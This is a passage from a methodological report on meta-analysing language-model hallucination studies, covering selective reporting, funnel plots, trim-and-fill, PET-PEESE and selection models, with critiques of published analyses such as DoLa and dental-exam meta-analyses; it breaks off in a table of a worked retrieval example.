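Both approaches produce rankings, which hide how close the estimates are. From the indirect evidence alone, retrieval has about an 83% chance of being better than the self-checking prompt, if the analyst had no preference beforehand. Adding the one direct test lowers the chance to 46% and reverses the ranking. Reporting the intervals, 0.40 to 1.39 before the direct test and 0.66 to 1.57 after it, would have shown readers that the order was uncertain in both cases, because both intervals include 1. Chaimani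 and colleagues call it misleading to rely on the probability of being best without accounting for its uncertainty.

Comparing many pairs of models adds to the problem. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on the same 1,497 questions and found accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three did after correction for the number of tests. One of those three narrowly missed significance in another reasonable analysis.

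Readers of latent-scale rankings also have to check what the error bars mean. Those in Ho and colleagues' paper show how far a capability estimate can move before the fitted equation's overall error grows by 5%, so they are not 95% confidence intervals. The ten most capable models in that analysis lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at the estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. An analyst can get a more useful interval by repeatedly resampling whole benchmarks, refitting the scale and recording each model's rank. The leaderboard should then show each model's range of ranks, such as second to seventh.

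## Detecting selective reporting

The methods so far can only combine published results. If researchers choose what to publish based on the results, the pooled effect will be too favourable even if the analyst makes no mistakes.

### How selection happens

A team may abandon a study because the mitigation did not work, or publish it without the benchmarks where the mitigation failed. It may also try several metrics, judges or prompts and report only the most favourable results. It may compare the mitigation with a weak baseline, which exaggerates the benefit even if the team reports every result.

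The effect of omitting benchmarks is easy to calculate. Suppose a team tests a useless mitigation on several benchmarks with equal standard errors and reports only the best result.

| Benchmarks tried | Expected gain in the best result | Chance that at least one gain is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors | 11.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 22.4% |
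| 20 | 1.87 standard errors | 39.7% |

With 200 questions per run and a hallucination rate of 30%, the standard error of the difference in rates between two runs is about 4.6 percentage points. If a mitigation does nothing, the best of five such tests would still show a fall of about 5.3 points on average.

Choosing among metrics has a smaller effect if the metrics score the same outputs, because their chance errors are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). For five metrics with a correlation of 0.8, the expected gain is 0.52 standard errors.

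Selective reporting is more harmful when a mitigation's true effect varies between benchmarks. Suppose a mitigation has no effect on average, but its true log odds ratios have a standard deviation of 0.48, as in the invented example, and each result has a standard error of 0.20. The best of five results would then have an expected log odds ratio of −0.60, or an odds ratio of 0.55. Larger benchmarks would reduce this bias only slightly, because the mitigation usually does work on the benchmark that the team reports.

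The choice of metric can change how large an improvement appears, even when researchers report their results openly. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a decoding method that compares a model's next-word probabilities at its final layer with those at an earlier layer. It favours words whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the final one, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. Across four LLaMA models, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose by an average of 1.6 points. The share of probability that the model gave to true answers, another multiple-choice metric, rose by an average of 18.8 points.

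The gains of 12 to 17 points cited in the paper's abstract match a third metric for written answers, the share that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. The 33-billion-parameter model gained the most on this metric because it declined to answer far less often with DoLa, so more of its answers were informative. But its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so a reviewer who counts false answers would record that DoLa harmed this model's results.

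The choice of judge can also reverse a result. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had a model criticise and revise its answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 3.1 points with a Llama judge and 2.7 points with a Qwen judge, but fell by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. A team that ran all three judges and reported only the Llama result would present a disputed effect as a clear success.

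### Weak baselines

The best evidence on weak baselines comes from outside hallucination research. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations about fluids and similar systems faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine learning solution with a slow, precise standard one, although the standard method can also run faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient standard method.

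McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. In one case, a reported 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. These reruns are stronger evidence than the researchers' own judgments about which baselines were fair.

In hallucination research, a baseline can be weak because the model picks its words too randomly. *DoLa* and similar contrastive methods exclude words to which the final layer assigns a low probability. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested such methods on models that describe images. In free-form descriptions, the improvement came from this filter, not from the contrast. The filter makes sampling more like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, so a comparison with greedy decoding would have exposed the problem. *DeLTa*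 (2025), which introduces a rival decoding method, includes a baseline that applies only the filter.

A baseline can also be weak because its answers have a lower length limit. In Sun's test of self-criticism, the first answer could have up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and the revision up to 256. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. None of the three judges found a difference for revisions that were shorter than the first answer.

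Weak baselines are hard to detect statistically because they can inflate the results of large and small studies equally. The reviewer has to read how each team chose its baseline and check that the baseline run and the run compared with it had the same prompt, decoding settings, token limit and amount of tuning.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Most statistical checks for selective reporting test whether effect size is related to standard error. A funnel plot has one dot for each comparison, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, which is reversed to put the most precise results at the top. If every comparison has the same true effect *μ*, about 95% of the dots lie within *μ* ± 1.96*s*, where *s* is the standard error, and they form a symmetrical, upside-down funnel. If researchers leave out small studies with unfavourable results, one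 bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

Egger's regression tests for this asymmetry with a straight line:

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *e*

Here *y* is the effect size, and each comparison has a weight of 1/*s*². A slope *β*₁ that differs significantly from zero indicates asymmetry. The test assumes that effect size and standard error would be unrelated if nobody had selected the results.

For the five invented comparisons, the slope is −4.7, because the most precise result had almost no effect and the least precise had the largest. The p-value is 0.25, so even a slope this steep could easily be due to chance. Analysts usually want at least ten results before they run the test.

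Even a significant slope does not identify the cause, so Brini and Leung want reviewers to call the pattern a small-study effect, not publication bias. Small medical trials may be less rigorous, enrol sicker patients who benefit more, or deliver the treatment more carefully. Small hallucination benchmarks can differ in similar ways, for example if experts wrote a short set of obscure questions on which retrieval really helps more.

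Heterogeneity can cause asymmetry too. *Medication Adherence and its Predictors in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* found significant asymmetry (p = 0.027) in a set of results with an I-squared of 97.3%. It attributes the asymmetry to probable publication bias but warns that heterogeneity could be the cause, and the test alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill estimates how many results are missing and adds substitutes. The analyst ranks the *k* results by their distance from the pooled average and adds up the ranks on the side with too many results. If that sum is *T*, one common estimate of the number missing is

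*k*₀ = (4*T* − *k*(*k* + 1)) / (2*k* − 1)

The analyst removes the *k*₀ most extreme results from the fuller side, recalculates the average, and repeats these steps until *k*₀ stops changing. The analyst then restores the removed results and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the average.

For the invented data, *T* settles at 10 and *k*₀ at 1.1, which rounds to one missing result. Adding the mirror image of comparison D, which has a log odds ratio of +0.57, moves the pooled odds ratio from 0.62 to 0.73.

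The method assumes that the complete set of results would be symmetrical and that the most unfavourable results are missing. If researchers instead leave out all non-significant results, many of the missing results will be close to zero, and the mirror images it adds will be in the wrong places. Heterogeneity can also lead the method to add results that never existed.

Egger's regression and trim-and-fill can give conflicting results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 effects from 7 studies comparing how well language models and people persuade others. The average difference was close to zero, with an I-squared of 76%. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies, from which Hölbling et al. infer a low risk of publication bias.

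That inference is too strong, because trim-and-fill tests for an imbalance in the ranks on either side of the average and can miss a trend that the regression detects. Twelve effects are also few for either method. The selection process provides more direct evidence. Hölbling and colleagues included seven studies and excluded four more because the papers lacked necessary statistics and their authors did not supply them. Those four exclusions are a larger concern than either test result, although nothing suggests that the authors withheld the statistics because of the results.

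### PET-PEESE

The precision-effect test (PET), part of PET-PEESE, uses the same regression line as Egger's test but takes the intercept, *β*₀, from it instead. The intercept is the predicted effect in a study with a standard error of zero, where chance could not make an unfavourable result look favourable.

A straight line suits a useless mitigation. To be significant, its measured effect must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the bias grows in proportion to the standard error. If the mitigation works, precise studies are nearly always significant and suffer little selection, so the bias is concentrated in the imprecise ones. The second regression therefore uses the variance:

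*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s*² + *e*

This is PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error. The usual rule is to report the PEESE intercept if the PET intercept differs significantly from zero, and the PET intercept otherwise.

With only five comparisons, the correction can change the apparent direction of the effect:

| Method | Pooled odds ratio for the invented data |
|---|---|
| Random-effects, no correction | 0.62 |
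| Trim-and-fill | 0.73 |
| PEESE | 1.10 |
| PET | 1.50 |

The rule selects PET, whose estimate suggests that the mitigation increases hallucination. But its 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 8.4, so the data are compatible with a large decrease or a large increase. The estimate extrapolates below the smallest standard error in the data and depends heavily on comparison C, the only one with a standard error below 0.20.

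*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how design choices relate to accuracy in 92 open-weight language models, after allowing for model size and the amount of training data. It treated each benchmark as a study and used PET-PEESE to correct the estimates. Rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order, had a corrected effect of +1.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2). Another way of encoding word order had a corrected effect of +5.4 points, but the interval ran from −7.2 to +17.9.

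Each estimate used only six benchmarks. For one design choice, the method returned an effect of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, which can't be a realistic measure of uncertainty.

Egger's test was significant for five of the ten design choices, but omitted benchmarks are an unlikely cause. The team took its scores from a public leaderboard or ran the same tests itself, so developers could not leave out a benchmark on which their model did badly. More likely, some benchmarks with noisier scores also respond differently to design choices. Developers may still have withheld weak models, but a regression across six benchmarks can't detect that.

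### Selection models

A selection model describes the process that decides which results get published. In the version that Jack Vevea and Larry Hedges published in 1995, each range of p-values has its own relative chance of publication, *w*(*p*). The probability density of a published effect *y* is then

*g*(*y*) = *w*(*p*) × *f*(*y*) / *A*

where *f* is the usual random-effects distribution, with mean *μ* and variance *s*² + *τ*², and *A* is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer estimates *μ*, *τ* and the publication weights together.

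Suppose researchers publish every significantly favourable result and one in ten of the others. If the mitigation has no effect, 2.5% of all tests are significantly favourable, but about 20% of published tests are. The average published effect is 0.43 standard errors in the mitigation's favour. The model compares the observed share of significant results with the share expected for each value of *μ* and *τ*, then corrects the average.

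Selection models handle heterogeneity better than a funnel plot does because they include tau. But they need many results in each range of p-values, and they assume that publication depends on the p-value. This assumption is doubtful for hallucination tests, since many researchers never calculate a p-value. A team may care more about beating the best previous score, in which case the threshold for publication would change with every new paper.

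Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, built a model with a threshold for accuracy instead. They studied programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Larger datasets should make such programs more accurate, but in the published results, accuracy fell as datasets grew. Their model is

*accuracy* = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*

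where *n* is the size of the dataset and *A* is the accuracy that the programs approach with unlimited data. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so true accuracy rises with *n*. The last term, *w*, combines chance error with the inflation that occurs when researchers adjust a program to its own test data. Both parts shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Researchers publish only if the accuracy exceeds a threshold, and a method called truncated regression estimates the curve from the results above it.

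Saidi and colleagues compared three of their corrected estimates of *A* with later, larger studies:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Corrected limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later study | Size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93) | 75% | 1,026 |

The correction worked well for two disorders but was still too optimistic for autism, if the later study is representative. The curve does not apply to hallucination benchmarks, where *n* is the number of test questions and adding questions does not make a model more accurate. But the same threshold effect occurs when many teams use small tests and publish only their high scores.

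### Why these checks fit benchmarks poorly

Medical researchers choose how many patients to recruit, and small trials are cheap enough to abandon. But researchers who use TruthfulQA all have the same 817 questions, so their standard errors differ mainly because the models make different numbers of errors. Across benchmarks, the standard error depends mostly on which benchmark the team used. A slope in the funnel plot may therefore mean that the mitigation works better on small benchmarks than on large ones, rather than that teams reported selectively.

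The log odds ratio is also correlated with its own standard error. If a baseline run has 100 hallucinations in 500 answers and the mitigated run has 60 in 500, the log odds ratio is −0.61 and its standard error is 0.18. If the mitigated run has 30 instead, they are −1.37 and 0.22. The larger benefit has the larger standard error even though the number of questions is the same, so Egger's test can find asymmetry even when no results were selectively reported. Some tests used in medical meta-analysis avoid this by replacing the standard error with a function of the sample size, but that doesn't help if most of the results come from the same benchmark.

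Few meta-analyses of hallucination tests will have ten independent results for each mitigation. Reviewers with enough results can run Egger's test and a selection model as secondary checks. With fewer, it is better to look directly for missing results.

### Looking for missing results

In medicine, reviewers can use the ROB-ME ("risk of bias due to missing evidence") tool. They make a table with a row for each study and a column for each outcome, and record whether each result is available. For each missing result, the reviewers judge whether the researchers probably measured it and whether they left it out because of what it showed.

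For hallucination tests, the columns can be the benchmarks that a reader would expect. The reviewer should set the rule for choosing them in advance, such as including any benchmark that at least half of the earlier papers on the mitigation used. The next table does this for DoLa. It includes one paper that has not come up yet. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) compares DoLa with its own variants of the method. In FACTOR, a model has to pick the factually correct continuation of a passage. The last column contains two tests of reasoning.

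| Paper | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers | FACTOR | StrategyQA and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sakai and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sun | No | Yes, 200 questions | No | No |

A gap in the table is not evidence of misconduct. Sakai and colleagues may have left out written answers because those need a judge, and Sun set out to study generated text. A gap is more suspicious if the paper's code contains a script for the missing benchmark, or if the same team tested its other methods on that benchmark. The reviewer can then ask the researchers for the result.

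The table also allows a simple sensitivity analysis. Suppose eight available results have an average log odds ratio of −0.5, and four expected results are missing. If the mitigation had no effect in those four, the equally weighted average over all twelve would be −0.33, and the odds ratio would rise from 0.61 to 0.72. If the conclusion still holds under that assumption, the missing results matter less.

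Reviewers can also count unreported outcomes across a field. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, examined 2,289 papers on routing, which means choosing the part of a model, the model or the agent that handles each input. They worried mainly about papers that report better quality but not the extra computation or time required. About 22% of the papers reported an effect on quality but none on computation or speed. For methods that blend several components instead of picking one, 47% of papers gave no result for computation. Of the papers that gave one, 43% reported a reduction, but these made up only 22% of all papers on such methods.

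Mai and colleagues could not use funnel plots because they counted directions of effect and did not calculate effect sizes. Instead, they compared papers from named journals or conferences with preprints. Better quality was reported in 78.8% of the journal and conference papers and 73.5% of the preprints. After adjustment for year and type of routing, the odds ratio was 1.33 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). They found no such gap for computation or speed.

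The pattern is consistent with journals and conferences preferring papers that report gains in quality, but better methods may also be more likely to pass peer review. The comparison also misses studies that never became preprints. A reviewer of hallucination tests could repeat the comparison with effect sizes by adding publication status to a meta-regression.

McGreivy and Hakim found a stronger sign of omission. Among the 76 papers that claimed their methods were faster or needed less computation than standard methods, 80% said so in the abstract. They also sampled 60 papers on a technique widely known to be slower than standard methods, and only 12% of those reported relative speed or computation anywhere in the text. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

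### Comparing a method's own paper with later tests

Researchers often rerun older methods as baselines for new ones, so a reviewer can compare a method's effect in the paper that introduced it with its effect in later papers. Inventors have reason to make their method look good, and rivals to make it look beatable.

DoLa is a good test case because Sakai and colleagues ran it on the same four LLaMA models, with the same metrics and tuning procedure. The table shows DoLa's gain over ordinary decoding, in percentage points.

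| Model size (parameters) | Best answer ranked first: own paper | Same: later paper | Probability on true answers: own paper | Same: later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +6.6 | +9.3 | +23.2 | +16.1 |
| 13 billion | +0.6 | +2.2 | +21.6 | +16.3 |
| 33 billion | −1.2 | +1.6 | +12.8 | +10.6 |
| 65 billion | +0.3 | +2.5 | +17.7 | +12.2 |
| Average | +1.6 | +3.9 | +18.8 | +13.8 |

In the later paper, the average gain on the probability metric is about a quarter smaller, but the gain on the other metric is larger for all four models. If the original paper had exaggerated the effect, or the rivals had tuned the method less well, we would expect the first difference but not the second. Differences in implementation are a more plausible explanation. For example, Sakai and colleagues ran the two largest models in compressed form, although this can't explain the gaps for the smaller ones.

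The difference still affects which method appears best. On the probability metric, at least one of Sakai and colleagues' variants beats their own run of DoLa for every model, but none reaches the score that Chuang and colleagues originally published for DoLa on the same model.

Sun tested DoLa on a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with seven choices of layers. All seven scored between 58.0% and 60.0% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, below the 61.0% for greedy decoding. Picking the best of seven settings should have biased the comparison in DoLa's favor, so this is fairly good evidence against a gain of 12 points or more on that model. Sun also used a different judge and had to rewrite DoLa's code because it was incompatible with the newer model, so the test is not a replication of the original result.

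Papers that propose a rival method can also under-tune the method they compare it with. To tune DoLa, Chuang and colleagues divide a model's layers into two to four groups and use separate data to choose the best group for each task. *DeLTa* reports DoLa results for the early layers and for the late layers, without choosing between them. *PruneCD* (2025), which proposes another rival method, used the upper half of the layers for the DoLa results in its figures. The original TruthfulQA tests also used late layers, so that setting may be reasonable, but a fixed setting can underestimate what a tuned method would achieve.

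A reviewer should therefore match the model, benchmark and metric, check that the two baselines have similar scores, and record how each team tuned the method. With enough matched results, a meta-regression can include a variable for whether the method's inventors ran the test. Reruns by teams with no competing method are the most useful, because those teams have less reason to want the method to look good or bad.

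### Preventing selective reporting

Researchers can prevent much of this bias by preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before they see the results. For a hallucination test, the plan should name the models, benchmarks, prompts, judge and main metric, and state how the team will tune the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also want journals and conferences to accept registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal or conference commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the team follows the plan.

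Teams can cheat on preregistration more easily with benchmarks than with clinical trials, because they can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, see the result and register the plan the next day. A plan is more convincing if it names a benchmark or model that is not yet available. Brini and Leung recommend that reviewers register their own protocols too.

Full result tables are useful even without preregistration. They should give the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for every model, benchmark and prompt the team tried, with and without the mitigation. Researchers should also keep the answers so that others can score them with a new judge. Sun's largest gain on the standard comparison of prompts, about 12 points on 200 questions, came from prompts that made the model reason or revise before giving its final answer. Sun could not recover the answers from the step-by-step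 reasoning runs, so nobody can check whether rescoring with GPT-6 Astra would reverse that gain too.

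## What existing meta-analyses of language models found

A meta-analysis of language-model results depends on what earlier papers reported. The syntheses closest to a meta-analysis of hallucination mitigations cover retrieval in medicine, step-by-step prompting and dental examination questions. None has the hallucination rate as its main outcome, but a meta-analysis of hallucination results would have many of the same problems.

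### Retrieval in clinical tasks

In their 2025 meta-analysis, *Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation*, Siru Liu, Allison McCoy and Adam Wright reviewed 20 studies that tested a language model with and without retrieval. The pooled odds ratio for a good result was 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 1.53, where a ratio above 1 favours retrieval. For a bad result, the odds ratio would be 1/1.35, or 0.74.

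The outcome is the total effect of retrieval on performance in clinical tasks, which is broader than hallucination. If every task had right and wrong answers, an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise accuracy from 60% to 67%, or from 90% to 92%. Some of that gain could come from models answering questions they would otherwise have declined, which would not reduce the number of false statements.

Retrieval may also affect hallucination more than overall performance. In the study of 213 prescriptions, package inserts gave an odds ratio of 0.20 for hallucination, a much larger effect than 0.74. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes three more studies that fit this pattern. In one, retrieval eliminated hallucinations from a model's answers about the contrast agents used in radiology, and in another it cut hallucinations in public-health answers by more than 40%. In the third, which measured accuracy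 on questions about antibiotics for preventing a heart infection, retrieval left one model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of two others. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the choice of outcome explains the conflicting results.

A hospital considering retrieval for a new task also needs a prediction interval, which depends on tau. The standard error of the pooled log odds ratio is ln(1.53/1.19)/3.92, or 0.064. With 20 comparisons, a tau of 0.1 would give a prediction interval from 1.05 to 1.73, so retrieval would help with nearly every similar task. A tau of 0.2 would give an interval from 0.87 to 2.10, so retrieval would do harm on some tasks. The interval includes 1 once tau exceeds about 0.13.

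The published interval also sets an upper limit on tau. In a random-effects analysis, the standard error of the average is at least *τ*/√*k*, where *k* is the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons and a standard error of 0.064, tau cannot exceed 0.29. Readers can calculate this limit whenever a paper gives an uncorrected pooled interval but no measure of spread.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a large experiment, found a smaller benefit. It tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten biomedical datasets, using four retrieval methods and four collections of documents. Retrieval typically changed scores by only one or two percentage points, and sometimes lowered them. Switching from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one often made more difference than any form of retrieval.

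A gain of one or two percentage points from a baseline accuracy of 60% corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.04 to 1.09. Even the lower limit of the pooled interval, 1.19, would mean a gain of about four points. Selective reporting could explain part of the gap, since teams that build a retrieval system have reason to publish results for the tasks on which it works. But they may also build such systems mainly for tasks that depend on particular documents, such as a hospital's own guidelines, and retrieval really does help more on those tasks than on general biomedical questions.

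### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected results on this method by hand from more than 100 papers for *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They concluded that it helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, such as following a set of formal rules.

*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with automated data collection. The team's software scanned more than 300,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 for results on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4o then extracted each score from the papers' tables and searched the rest of the text for experimental details. The resulting database, LLMEvalDB, has 18,127 records from 1,737 papers. Extraction took one day and cost less than $500. The team estimated that experts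 would have needed about 350 hours.

Two doctoral students checked 40 records against the original papers. The scores were 98.8% correct, but the prompting method, which an analysis of prompting depends on, was correct only 86.3% of the time, with a standard error of about five percentage points. The students also counted a blank field as correct if the paper did not give the information. The prompting method is blank in about 30% of all records, and the number of worked examples in the prompt is blank in half.

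To measure the effect of step-by-step prompting, Park and colleagues looked for pairs of scores in the same table of a paper. The model, dataset, metric and number of worked examples had to match, so that only the prompting method differed. They then subtracted the score for direct prompting from the score for step-by-step prompting.

The table shows the average gain in points for five of the 11 task categories. An asterisk marks gains that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

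| Task | All papers | Peer-reviewed papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.61* | 13.53* |
| Symbolic and algorithmic reasoning | 8.85* | 9.13* |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 2.05* | 1.21 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.45* | 0.28 |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | 2.18 | 3.31 |

Park and colleagues take the last column as confirmation of their main finding. That is fair for the first two rows, but the evidence is weak for the other three, which are closer to hallucination tests. The gain on questions about a supplied text almost disappears when only peer-reviewed papers are included, although chance could explain much of that change because fewer papers remain.

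About 21% of the cases where step-by-step prompting lowered the score involved tests of faithfulness or fact-checking. Park and colleagues conclude that the method significantly worsens performance on such tasks, but this does not follow without knowing what share of all the comparisons involved them. If that share was also 21%, step-by-step prompting lowered scores on these tasks no more often than on others. Only 4.6% of the cases where adding worked examples lowered the score involved faithfulness, which hints at a real problem with step-by-step prompting, but the two sets of comparisons may contain different tasks.

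### What the missing variances conceal

LLMEvalDB records neither standard errors nor the number of test questions, so Park and colleagues could not give more weight to more precise results. A difference measured on 50 questions can count as much as one measured on 5,000. Park and colleagues tested significance by resampling the differences, a reasonable way to judge an average when the individual standard errors are missing.

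Resampling cannot separate real variation from chance error. When both prompts contained worked examples, the median gain from step-by-step prompting was 0.9 points, and the middle half of the gains ran from −1.2 to +3.7, a span of 4.9 points. Chance alone would produce a span of about six points if every dataset had 200 questions, models answered about 70% of them correctly, and the two runs were independent. With 1,000 questions per dataset, the span would be a little under three points. The published spread could therefore be mostly chance or mostly real variation, depending on the size of the datasets.

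Adding the number of questions to the database would solve much of this problem, because an analyst could then calculate the number of correct answers from each accuracy score. For hallucination results, the analyst would also need the number of abstentions.

### Dental questions and absolute scores

Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, pooled the scores themselves from 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1%. I-squared was 91.5%, and the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would be expected to fall, ran from 29.7% to 91.7%.

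The studies varied widely in difficulty and quality. Each used between 7 and 1,461 questions, and in 21 of the 39 the researchers wrote the questions themselves. Dashti and colleagues judged 22 studies to be at high risk of bias because of how the questions were chosen. They also entered each model in a study as a separate result, although the models answered the same questions.

In their abstract, Dashti and colleagues name Microsoft's Copilot, at about 75%, and ChatGPT-4, at about 73%, as the most accurate systems. But Copilot's 95% interval runs from 14% to 100%, which is too wide to support its place in the ranking. The subgroup's published I-squared and p-value match a set of only two results. With two results, the *t* multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7. Yet the researchers say they counted Bing Chat as Copilot, and their table lists ten studies of Bing.

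The check that leaves out one study at a time gave averages from 64.1% to 65.7%, all above the pooled average of 63.7%. Leaving out a low-scoring study should raise the average and leaving out a high-scoring one should lower it, so the pooled average would normally lie inside the range. The range probably comes from the common-effect analysis, whose average was 64.9%.

Even without its flaws, this analysis would tell us little about current models. Its search ended in January 2025, and 68 of the tests were of ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 alone averaged nine points higher than the whole set, so the pooled figure depends on the mix of older and newer models. Dashti and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate applies only to the versions tested, but in their conclusion, published in May 2026, they still describe what models "currently achieve".

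The prediction interval does not solve this problem because it assumes that new results come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is not true of results from a model several generations newer.

### The same data as differences

The studies that Dashti and colleagues collected also show that differences between models can be much more stable than each model's accuracy. Nine of them tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of at least 100 questions. The odds ratios below, calculated from the published accuracies, compare GPT-4's odds of a correct answer with GPT-3.5's.

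| Question set | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US licensing examinations | 1,461 | 43.3% | 62.7% | 2.2 |
| Periodontology, US study | 1,312 | 64.9% | 79.6% | 2.1 |
| Korean dental hygienist examination | 777 | 61.3% | 74.2% | 1.8 |
| Periodontics, Canadian study | 311 | 57.9% | 73.6% | 2.0 |
| Oral surgery, Singapore | 259 | 62.2% | 76.8% | 2.0 |
| Japanese dentist examination | 185 | 51.9% | 73.5% | 2.6 |
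| Restorative dentistry and endodontics, Germany | 151 | 25.0% | 62.0% | 4.9 |
| General dentistry, Canada | 143 | 61.3% | 76.9% | 2.1 |
| Board and admission tests, knowledge questions | 122 | 78.0% | 88.0% | 2.1 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy ranges from 25% to 78%, but eight of the nine odds ratios comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lie between 1.8 and 2.6. On the log odds scale, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau is 0.50 for GPT-3.5's scores, 0.41 for GPT-4's and only 0.13 for the difference between them. I-squared is 96%, 94% and 43% respectively. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the German question set, and without it the odds ratios vary no more than chance would predict.

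These figures treat the two models' runs as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Results from smaller studies vary much more, as expected from their larger chance errors. The figures also compare two models rather than one model with and without a mitigation, but the same reasoning applies to mitigations. A hard exam lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the odds ratio, whereas it directly affects an average of absolute scores.

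### How long a difference stays valid

A difference can also go out of date as baseline models change. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested several models on finding medication problems, with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved the accuracy of every model except the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from 51% to 49%. The two-point fall may be chance, but a strong model's training may already cover much of what retrieval supplies. If so, a pooled effect from older models would overstate the benefit for newer ones.

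The findings on step-by-step prompting have probably become outdated faster. Park and colleagues left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before they answer, because too few results were available. Training already teaches these models to reason step by step, so the instruction adds little, and an average gain measured on GPT-4 is a poor guide to what the same prompt would do now.

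Retrieval should stay useful longest when the documents contain facts no model could have learned in training, such as a hospital's own protocols or a drug approved last week. A pooled effect from tests with such documents is more likely to hold for the next generation of models than one from textbook questions. Reviewers can check this by ordering the comparisons by model release date and seeing whether the effect shrinks.

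Automated extraction makes it easy to repeat that check as new models appear. It saves the most work in copying scores, where GPT-4o made few mistakes. People should still verify which row of a table is the baseline and which is the mitigation, because confusing them can reverse the sign of an effect.

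## A worked meta-analysis of published retrieval results

Retrieval suits a worked example because researchers have tested it often, with conflicting results. The meta-analysis tests whether giving a language model retrieved or supplied reference text lowers the odds of a hallucinated or incorrect answer, compared with the same model answering the same questions without the text.

This calculation is an illustration made for this report, not a systematic review. It uses a handful of studies from 2025 and 2026, with no exhaustive search, registered protocol or second person to check the numbers.

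### Rules for choosing the comparisons

A study qualifies if it gives counts for both runs, or percentages and totals from which a reader can recover them. Each study contributes one comparison, chosen as follows:

- If a study tested several models, use the one with the lowest error rate without the text, among those with recoverable counts.
- If it tested several sources of text, use the run in which the model answered the most questions, because a refusal avoids an error without supplying an answer.
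- Count hallucinations if the researchers labelled them, and otherwise answers they marked wrong.
- Divide by all questions or responses, including refusals.

The first rule slightly understates the benefit, since the lowest measured baseline rate is probably due partly to luck. The results were also public before the rules existed, so it matters how much the answer changes under other rules.

### The six studies

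In the first comparison, from the prescription study by Liu and colleagues, package inserts reduced the number of reviews with a hallucination from 42 to 10 out of 213.

The second comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026). They asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, with and without the five most relevant passages in the prompt. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had a reference answer but was not told which model it was grading or whether that model had the passages.

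| Model | Hallucinations without passages | With passages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
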